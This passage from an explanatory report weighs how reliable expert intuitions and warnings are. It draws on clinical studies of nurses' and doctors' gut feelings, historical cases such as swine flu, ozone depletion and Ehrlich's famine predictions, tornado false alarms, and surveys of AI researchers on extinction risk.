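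Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, avoided this problem by having nurses at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota rate their worry about every patient from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift and whenever it changed. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts. On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of moving to intensive care. After a rating of 3 or 4 the chance was 2.6% (a likelihood ratio of 17.8), and after a rating of 4 it was 5.8% (a ratio of 40.4). The paper's discussion section mistakenly gives the ratio of 40.4 for ratings of 3 or more.

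These ratios are much more precise than the Flemish one, but the nurses' worry was not necessarily unexplained. The nurses knew the patients' vital signs and could reason from them, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues say they cannot separate intuition from analysis. The nurses also acted on their worry. When they gave a rating of 4, they called a doctor or other senior clinician 98% of the time, and those calls could have led to some transfers to intensive care and prevented others.

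### Doctors' gut feelings about cancer

Cancer is a harder test because symptoms can be vague and a diagnosis may take months. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) combined four studies of general practitioners (GPs). The odds of cancer were 4.2 times as high for patients who prompted a gut feeling as for those who did not (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 7.9).

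That figure compares patients with and without the feeling, so it is larger than the likelihood ratio. The published counts give likelihood ratios of 1.6 to 4.8 for the four studies. The lowest comes from Danish patients whom GPs had already referred for possible cancer, so a gut feeling could add less there. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* reports that Spanish GPs felt alarm in 22% of consultations, and for about 59% of the patients who were diagnosed with cancer within two months, which implies a ratio of roughly 2.7.

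Some of these ratios may be too high, because doctors look harder for cancer when they suspect it. In one Norwegian study, GPs investigated 90% of the patients they had a gut feeling about and 31% of the others, so they may have missed more cancers in the second group.

Friedemann Smith and colleagues also found that doctors sometimes hide such feelings. Some specialists had rejected referrals that were based on a gut feeling, and some GPs chose tests that did not need a specialist's approval or left the feeling out of their letters. A specialist reading such a letter sees only the stated argument and may underestimate how worried the GP is.

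### Whether worry adds to vital signs or repeats them

The English and Riga studies suggest that gut feelings mostly reflect signs that doctors can record. Researchers can test whether worry adds anything by comparing predictions based on measurements alone with predictions that also include the worry.

Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, did this with records of 63,285 intensive care patients in the United States. They did not ask nurses about their worry, but inferred it from how often the nurses recorded observations, on the theory that worried nurses check more often. They then tried to predict, 12 hours ahead, which patients would die or have a cardiac arrest:

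| Basis of the prediction | Share of deteriorating patients it identified | Share of its alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 24% | 88% |
| Inferred worry | 23% | 81% |
| Both | 28% | 74% |

The combination did better than either alone, as expected if worry contains some information that vital signs lack. The study may exaggerate the benefit for two reasons. Nurses may check a patient often because a doctor ordered it, so the measure could partly reflect the doctor's assessment. The researchers also fitted the combined model to their data but used a standard scoring rule for the vital signs, so some of the improvement may come from the fitting.

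Wan and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a warning display that used similar records of nurses' behaviour. Patients in units with the display had a 35.6% lower risk of death than patients in other units. This suggests that information about nurses' concern can save lives, although the training and the design of the display may also have contributed.

Other recent studies compare judgment with measurements but don't isolate unexplained worry. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) covers 361,927 visits to an emergency department in Rome. The urgency category nurses chose when patients arrived predicted death or intensive care within a day about as well as the best of five vital-sign scores, and better than the other four. But the nurses used vital signs to choose the category, so the study doesn't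 show how much their intuition added.

*Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,634 emergency calls in a Brazilian hospital. After calls for worry alone, 40% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 50% after calls for abnormal vital signs alone. Worry was therefore a useful warning even when no vital sign had crossed the hospital's limits. Gentil and colleagues suggest that worried nurses may have got help to patients earlier and so prevented some transfers, but those patients could also have been less ill to begin with.

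The review *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* found that adding surgeons' overall impression to a scoring tool can improve its predictions of complications, but usually not by much.

These studies suggest that worry often reflects signs already recorded but can add a modest amount of information. It probably adds most when the measurements are poor. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) reports that common early warning scores often detect fewer than a quarter of serious events on hospital wards, so an observant nurse may notice many that the scores miss.

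### How often worry is a false alarm

Most of the worries in these studies were false alarms:

| Who was worried | Outcome | Likelihood ratio | Probability before | Probability after worry | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish doctors, about children who seemed not seriously ill | Serious infection | 25.5 | 0.18% | 4.3% | 96% |
| English clinicians | Hospital admission | 1.9 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 98% |
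| Riga doctors | Serious bacterial infection | 3.1 | 28% | 55% | 45% |
| Mayo Clinic nurses, rating 3 or 4 | Intensive care | 17.8 | 0.15% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPs in the four cancer studies, counts added together | Cancer | 2.6 | 2.6% | 6.3% | 94% |
| Rome nurses, most urgent category | Death or intensive care | 17.0 | 1.2% | 16.7% | 83% |

The share of false alarms is a poor measure of clinicians' skill because it depends heavily on the base rate of serious illness. The Riga doctors had one of the lower likelihood ratios, but they had the smallest share of false alarms because more than a quarter of their patients were seriously ill.

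The figures also depend on what counts as a real danger. At the Mayo Clinic, 97% of the high ratings were false alarms if only a move to intensive care counts. But reviewers who did not know the ratings examined 492 cases that the nurses had flagged and judged that the patient had been deteriorating in 77% of them. Some of those patients may have avoided intensive care because the nurse called for help.

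Worry also tended to be less informative when clinicians reported it more often. The Flemish doctors had a gut feeling about 1.4% of the children who seemed not seriously ill, while the English clinicians and Spanish GPs were alarmed by a fifth of their patients and had much lower ratios. The studies differ in other ways, but the Mayo Clinic nurses show the same pattern within one hospital, where the rarest rating was the most informative. A minister who hears that an expert has a bad feeling about a dam should ask how many other dams the expert has felt that way about.

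### Kahneman and Klein on when to trust intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition often works. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, settled on two conditions for skilled intuition:

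- **A regular environment.** There must be stable relationships between signs that a person could notice and what happens next.
- **Practice with feedback.** The person must have had long practice in that environment, with rapid and clear feedback on whether their judgments were right.

Both conditions follow from the idea that intuition is recognition. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill is matching the baby to patterns in memory, much as people recognise that a friend is tired. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but could not at first explain how. Researchers asked the nurses about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers used what they had learned to train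 new nurses, which turned the original nurses' private evidence into an argument that others could examine.

Feedback can also teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching their tongues but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

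Confidence is a poor sign that the two conditions are met. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. An intuition that comes from a misleading shortcut can feel the same as one that comes from skill.

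### Which conditions hold for clinicians

Clinicians usually meet the first condition, because serious illness tends to produce signs they could learn to notice. Whether they meet the second depends on the job. A ward nurse often learns within a day whether a patient got worse, but a GP may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer. The hardest cases are also rare. Only about one in 560 of the Flemish children who did not seem seriously ill had a serious infection, so a doctor could work for a long time without seeing such a case. Van den Bruel told the University of Oxford that vaccination has made serious infections rarer, so doctors now have less experience of them.

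Treatment can distort the feedback as well. The English clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and to 26% of the others. Most of these children would have recovered without antibiotics, but a doctor who prescribes them and sees the child recover may conclude that the worry was justified.

If practice with feedback matters, experienced clinicians should have more accurate feelings, but the evidence on this is mixed:

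- At the Mayo Clinic, reviewers confirmed 79% of the cases flagged by nurses with more than a year's experience and 68% of those flagged by newer nurses.
- In a Dutch study that Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed, 43% of the patients whom GPs with more than 15 years' experience referred on a gut feeling had cancer, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs. Some of this gap could arise if the experienced GPs had older patients.
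- The likelihood ratio in Riga was 4.9 for specialists and 2.4 for trainees, but the study was too small to show that the difference was real.
- Van den Bruel and colleagues found no improvement with experience in Flanders.

Nurses improved most clearly in their first year or so, in a job with fast feedback, which fits Kahneman and Klein's account. The Dutch result fits less well because GPs get slow feedback about cancer.

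### Experts judging an event that has never happened

An expert who warns of an unprecedented disaster cannot meet the second condition for the disaster itself, because nobody has seen a case and learned which signs come before one. The first condition may still hold. A new kind of dam, for example, might give clear signs before it fails, even though nobody yet knows what they are. Kahneman and Klein are more pessimistic about long-term political forecasts. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better at these than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that large historical developments are too complex to predict.

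One objection is that people may be able to sense that something is wrong without having seen a disaster. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research suggesting that a gut feeling depends more on knowing what is normal than on knowing the serious illness. Kahneman and Klein likewise regard the ability to notice an abnormal situation as a mark of real expertise. An engineer who has inspected hundreds of dams may therefore be right that a new one is behaving strangely, and an AI researcher may be good at noticing odd behaviour in a model.

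This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is. Researchers followed the Flemish children and found that about 4% of those who prompted a gut feeling despite a reassuring examination had a serious infection. For a new danger, there are no past cases from which to calculate such a figure. The engineer's unease might precede a collapse one time in ten or one time in a million, and the strength of the feeling doesn't show which. An expert's unexplained calm about a new danger doesn't show how likely a disaster is either.

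Experts can also have good intuition about one part of a problem and poor intuition about another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict rain better than hail. The engineer may reliably judge how concrete cracks but have no relevant experience of how a new design behaves in an earthquake. A minister should therefore ask which part of the problem the worry concerns, and how often the expert has judged something similar and then learned the result. If the expert has that experience but can't explain the worry, an interviewer could ask about specific past cases, as the researchers did with the neonatal nurses.

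## The historical record of expert warnings

Researchers can measure how accurate doctors' worries are because hospitals keep records of every patient, including those nobody worried about. No comparable record exists of warnings to governments, so researchers must compile their own lists. Their estimates of how often the warnings proved right have ranged from never to more than half the time.

Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who followed up 31 public controversies over health and technology between 1948 and 1971. Another researcher had chosen the cases in the 1970s. A generation later, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken.

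For the unpublished study *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011), Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong asked experts and searched the literature for past alarms that resembled the one over climate change. They received 71 suggestions, kept 26, and concluded that none of the 26 forecasts had been accurate. The statistician Andrew Gelman knew two of the cases well and disputed their scoring of both. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he points out that Green and Armstrong recorded the forecast about radon gas in homes as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon prevents cancer. Most specialists believe that it causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States.

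Mazur's list is the better guide because someone else chose the cases for a different purpose. It still includes only warnings that became public controversies, so it omits those that a regulator dealt with quietly or that nobody reported.

A minister could easily misuse a figure like Mazur's 58%. It describes dangers that someone had already warned about, so it corresponds to the 14% in the first example, not the 2% base rate. Multiplying it by a likelihood ratio for the same warning would count the warning twice.

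Mazur also looked for features that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen groups. Warnings that sources or journalists had promoted heavily were as likely to be true as those that got routine coverage, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1 for heavy promotion. With only 31 cases, Mazur could have missed a modest effect of promotion, but probably not a large one.

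### The European review of alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation often say it leads governments to act on imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tested this claim for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that someone had called over-regulation or a false alarm, then checked each against reviews by scientific bodies.

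Their definition of a regulatory false positive has two parts. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban or a compulsory label. Later evidence must also show, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases met both conditions:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
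| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false positives were a cancer label on the sweetener saccharin, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

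Four false positives in 88 cases is about 5%, but that figure depends heavily on which cases are counted. Counting only the real risks and the false positives gives 4 in 32, or 13%. Measuring how often warnings are wrong, whether or not anyone regulated, also requires looking at the eleven unregulated alarms. If all of them were false, the share would be 15 in 43, or 35%. Some were not false, since they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

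Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the analysis counted many uncertain risks as real. Its reasons for doing so included claimed statistical associations, deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions, and the lack of a known safe dose. Such standards can make even a non-existent risk look real. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. For instance, Mazur's reviewer calls the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner class it as uncertain.

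The category of uncertain cases will always be large, because harmlessness is so hard to establish that harmless things can remain classed as uncertain for decades. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

The sample is a bigger problem. Hansen and Tickner started from complaints about over-regulation, most of which came from four works. Their result therefore shows that those critics were often wrong, but measuring how often warnings are right would require a sample of warnings. The result also doesn't support their conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, because the agency had deliberately collected cases of missed dangers in a separate exercise.

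### Hindsight, forgotten alarms and prevented harm

Even with a fair list of warnings, knowing the outcome affects how people judge each one. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had supposedly ended, giving each group a different ending. When he asked how likely each ending had been beforehand, people gave a higher probability to the one they had been told. People will therefore judge a warning to be better or worse founded than it was, depending on whether it came true.

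People also remember warnings selectively. After a disaster, journalists and inquiries look for whoever predicted it, but few people investigate who predicted a disaster that never came. Political opponents of regulation instead collect the warnings that proved wrong. Neither collection shows how often expert warnings are right, because neither includes all the warnings that were made.

Some warnings also prevent the harm they predict. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, 40 of them about real dangers, and governments act in time to avert 20 of those. Only 20 disasters happen, so anyone who scores the experts by outcomes will credit them with 20 correct warnings instead of 40. To tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm, one has to go back to the experts' argument and work out what would have happened without the precautions.

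### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with influenza, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed tens of millions of people. According to Hansen and Tickner, experts gave several reasons to expect an epidemic the following winter:

- New strains usually appeared at a low level late in one season and returned in force the next.
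- Major epidemics seemed to come every eleven years.
- Virulent strains seemed to return after sixty or seventy years.
- No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population. President Ford called in leading scientists, who voted unanimously for the programme, and he then asked Congress for $135 million. Several of the scientists later said the meeting had felt like a formality.

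The swine flu epidemic never came. By December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The rate was about one in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people and less than one in a million among others. The government suspended the programme after vaccinating some 40 million people. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an inquiry for the incoming health secretary, described how the health authorities progressively lost credibility.

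Acting on a small probability was still defensible. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States an estimated $3.9 billion, so if vaccination could have prevented all of a similar loss, $135 million was worth spending at any probability of a pandemic above about 3.5%. If it could have prevented half, the threshold was about 7%. The side effects would not have changed the conclusion much. At the higher reported rate, vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of the nerve disease and, at the same death rate, about 110 deaths, compared with the 33,000 Americans killed by the 1968 pandemic.

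A closer look at the reasons for the forecast would still have lowered confidence in it. The eleven-year cycle rested on epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which would put the next one in 1979, not 1977. The sixty-year cycle rested on very few past cases. The claim that every new strain had caused an epidemic was also weaker than it seemed, because a strain that died out after infecting a few hundred people would probably have gone unnoticed.

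The arguments were most relevant to the question of when to vaccinate. One adviser, Russell Alexander, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, because he was wary of injecting 200 million people with anything. Sencer and a few colleagues discussed the idea during a break and rejected it. They had a good reason, since massive outbreaks in 1957 had begun when only about a quarter of the doses had been given. But the full committee never properly debated the idea. Neustadt and Fineberg report that Alexander seemed "unimpassioned", and that some members barely remembered his suggestion. The committee paid too little attention to an important argument partly because Alexander did not sound alarmed.

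More evidence then emerged in favour of waiting. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Sencer said that he reconsidered the programme several times. Changing course would have been easier if the original plan had specified which findings would justify storing the vaccine instead of using it.

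### Ozone depletion

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. They reasoned that CFCs are stable enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because each reaction cycle leaves it free to start another.

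Manufacturers called the theory of ozone depletion by CFCs speculative, but other scientists could test each step of it without waiting for a disaster. They found CFCs throughout the lower atmosphere and chlorine compounds in the stratosphere. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978. But estimates of the eventual ozone loss kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 16% in 1979 and at only 2 to 4% in 1984.

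In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by more than a third each spring. Nobody had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. In 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). They later tightened the agreement to ban nearly all production. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. In a NASA-led simulation of a world without the treaty, two thirds of the ozone disappeared by 2065.

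A list that scored warnings by outcomes could count this one as a false alarm, because the worst never happened. Hansen and Tickner found it on such a list, in a 1994 book critical of environmentalists, and reclassified it as a real risk.

A minister would have done better to examine the argument than to follow either the alarm or the reassurance from industry. The argument identified the cause correctly, and attacking its authors' motives could not refute it. It was less reliable on the size of the harm, and someone who relied only on the latest estimate would have relaxed in 1984. Because the mechanism was well supported but the estimate kept changing, there was reason to expect that the harm might prove larger or smaller than estimated.

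### Ehrlich's famine predictions

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He reasoned that the world's population, growing by about 2% a year, would double in 35 years, and that food production in poor countries could not keep up. He endorsed a proposal to deny food aid to countries considered beyond saving, and thought India was probably one of them.

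Governments and international agencies expanded their support for family planning. In the mid-1970s, India sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure or by force. Fears like Ehrlich's helped make such measures respectable, but he did not cause the sterilisations, since India's population programme dated from the early 1950s.

Famines occurred in the 1970s, including a terrible one in Bangladesh, but they killed far fewer than the hundreds of millions of people Ehrlich had predicted. The world's population grew much as he expected, from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion today, but he was wrong about the food supply. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, as farmers adopted new high-yielding varieties, fertiliser and irrigation.

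The warning was not what prevented the harm in this case, because the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had begun the work behind the new wheat in the 1940s, and India was importing the seed in bulk before the book appeared.

Examining the argument would have helped more in this case than in the other three. Ehrlich's population arithmetic was easy to confirm, which could make his whole case seem rigorous, but his conclusion also depended on a forecast of crop yields. Ehrlich studied butterflies, and agronomists knew far more about yields. A minister who asked them about yields would have learned that India had just brought in a record wheat harvest. The worry about feeding a growing population was reasonable and justified more agricultural research. The claim that nothing could be done, which made cutting off aid seem acceptable, had the least support.

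### Forecasts of COVID-19 in March 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst regularly asked US specialists in infectious disease for numerical forecasts. In mid-March 2020, the specialists' combined estimate was that the country would have reported about 20,000 cases by 29 March. The actual count was more than 120,000. They also expected about 200,000 deaths by the end of the year, with a range extending beyond a million. About 350,000 people died, well within that range.

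Many experts were already very alarmed. On 16 March, a team at Imperial College London estimated that 2.2 million Americans could die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. That day the White House asked people to avoid gatherings of more than ten, and within weeks most states had ordered residents to stay at home. These decisions do not seem to have depended on the case forecasts.

Simple arithmetic would have exposed a problem with the short-term forecast. Reported cases had risen from about 600 on 9 March to about 4,500 on 16 March, doubling roughly every two and a half days. For cases to reach only 20,000 by 29 March, growth would have had to slow almost immediately to one doubling every six days. Continuing the recent trend would have given about 190,000, which is too high but proportionally much closer to the actual count.

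The specialists may have had reasons for their lower figure. Reported cases depended on the supply of tests as well as on the virus, and nobody knew how fast laboratories would expand. Still, a minister could have asked what growth rate the forecast assumed and why growth should slow so soon. Following the experts' alarm would have led to better decisions here than following their case forecast, and checking the forecast's reasoning would have shown which to trust.

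### Whether climate scientists understate

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists are biased toward understatement. They think scientists value restraint so highly that they demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". Fear of being called alarmist may strengthen this habit, since critics have long accused climate researchers of exaggerating to attract attention and funding.

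Several projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, underestimated climate change. In 2001, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. In 2007, Arctic summer sea ice shrank further than any of the IPCC's models had simulated. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release. However, its first report, in 1990, projected too much warming.

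Brysse and colleagues relied on a small number of earlier comparisons, some of which used overlapping data. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, also questions their explanation, arguing that the examples show scientists preferring what they can quantify to qualitative reasoning. If researchers cannot yet calculate how fast an ice sheet might break up, they may leave the break-up out of their totals even if they have no fear of seeming dramatic. Under either explanation, listeners face much the same problem, because the published figure omits a danger that the scientists know about, and the remedy is to ask what the figure leaves out.

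Later tests are less favourable to the thesis. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 comparison of mid-1990s projections with three decades of satellite measurements. The IPCC's best estimate was a rise of 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9, according to heise online's *Climate change*. But the projection understated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so other errors must have partly offset this. For temperature, Calibration Ledger's *Hausfather et al* summarises a 2020 study of 17 models published between 1970 and 2007. Fourteen were consistent with the warming that followed, after the researchers corrected for actual emissions.

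In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC technical summaries, the shorter summaries for policymakers, and newspapers. The policy summaries leaned towards the severe end of the technical evidence, and the newspapers leaned further. Both did so mainly by emphasising the higher figures in a range, and both stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepts. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, reports that the shift between the two kinds of summary was 4 to 13% of the maximum possible on the scale, which is fairly small.

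This finding is compatible with that of Brysse and colleagues because they compared projections with outcomes, while Galiani and colleagues compared one document with another. A summary that stresses the top of the range could be closer to the truth if the technical evidence understates a danger, but it will mislead if that evidence is accurate. The record suggests that projections of average temperature have been good and those of ice loss too low, so a minister should not apply a single correction to everything climate scientists say. It would be safer to read the full range for each quantity and check how past projections of it turned out.

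### Whether false tornado warnings reduce later response

Roulston and Smith assumed in their model of the boy who cried wolf that people heed warnings less after many false alarms. Tornado warnings are a good test of this assumption because about three quarters of U.S. warnings are false alarms, and the share varies by location.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties in areas with different recent false-alarm rates. After controlling for other influences, such as tornado strength and time of day, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. This is consistent with people taking shelter more slowly after hearing many false warnings, although Simmons and Sutter did not measure how people responded.

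Surveys of how people respond to tornado warnings have produced conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, although a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict what residents believed it to be. Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and protective action. Respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

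If people do not know how often local warnings are false, they are probably not deliberately discounting them. They might still react to experience without keeping count, or counties with many false alarms might differ in some other way that slows people's response. The effect on casualties is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence is too mixed to justify withholding a warning about a deadly danger to protect the credibility of the next one.

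Warnings about rare national dangers may work differently from tornado warnings. A false tornado warning usually wastes less than an hour, and people know that tornadoes are real because they see the damage on the news. The swine flu programme asked 200 million people to accept an injection, which harmed some of them. The health authorities lost credibility because of delays and side effects, as well as because the epidemic never came, so their experience doesn't show how an inexpensive, harmless false alarm would have affected public trust. They could have limited the loss of trust by telling the public at the start that the epidemic might well not come and explaining why the vaccine was worth making anyway.

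## Surveys and forecasting panels on the risks of AI

In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. The signatures show that people within the field shared this worry, but not how common it was, because nobody knows how many people read the statement and decided not to sign.

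A count of signatures doesn't show what share of a group agrees with a statement. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories would be about 23% of 5,000 eligible employees, but less than 5% of 25,000. Even an exact staff count would not show how many employees agreed, since those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their employer or never seen the statement.

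A signature is also weak evidence of how worried the signer is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign the 2023 statement as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, and organisers who want many names have a reason to choose wording that both will accept. The public warnings of September 2026, reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), also have no denominator, so they don't show what share of experts agree.

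One advantage of statements over anonymous surveys is that everyone can see who signed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm serves the same function. But a minister who wants to know what the field as a whole believes needs a survey of a defined group, with a count of those who don't reply.

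### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, which Grace leads, runs the longest series of such surveys. In October 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Few were simply optimists or pessimists. Although 68% thought AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

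Newspapers mostly reported that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction, but 5% was the median answer to a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kestin and Soares, who adapted the question for their Harvard audience, note that the mean answer was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. A minister who would take some precaution at a 10% risk would therefore act on the mean but not on the median. The mean is the right summary if each respondent is equally likely to be correct, and the median is safer if the highest answers are mostly careless, but the survey can't show which is true.

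The answers also depend on the wording of the question. AI Impacts used three versions, with medians of 5%, 5% and 10%. The version with the 10% median asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. This is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Describing how a disaster would happen probably makes it easier to imagine. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a group with a firm estimate would not have produced this pattern.

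A change in the response format can have a far larger effect. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked members of the public for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, the median was a few per cent. When it asked for "1 in X" odds and gave examples of rare events, the median fell below one in a million. People who seldom think about small probabilities may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI researchers work with numbers and might be less affected, but their training doesn't require them to estimate the chance of unprecedented events.

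The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", without mentioning extinction. The UCL team concluded that most of them were not mainly worried about the existential threat. This conflicts with the AI Impacts results less than it seems to, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of mass misinformation at 95% could reasonably name misinformation. More than half of the AI Impacts respondents also thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern.

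A policy preference is different again. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Like the council's four dam experts, researchers who agree on that may have entirely different reasons, and may disagree about whether the danger is extinction or the loss of jobs.

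AI Impacts has since released the results of its 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Judging by the title, the expected dates for advanced AI moved closer again.

### Who answers a survey

AI Impacts puts the response rate for its 2023 survey at 15%. Half of the respondents gave an estimate of at least 5%. Among all the researchers invited, the share who would give at least 5% could be anywhere from about 7.5%, if everyone who didn't respond would have given less, to about 92.5%, if they would all have given at least that much. The survey's value therefore depends on whether worried researchers were more likely to take part.

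Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presented the case that the survey leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this and similar criticisms with several pieces of evidence:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few left in protest when extinction came up.
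- Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before anyone mentioned extinction to them.
- Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs.

The last figure limits how much committed worriers could have distorted the median. If all of them had given high answers, removing those answers would move the median to roughly the old 45th percentile, which was also about 5%. AI Impacts also found that women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk.

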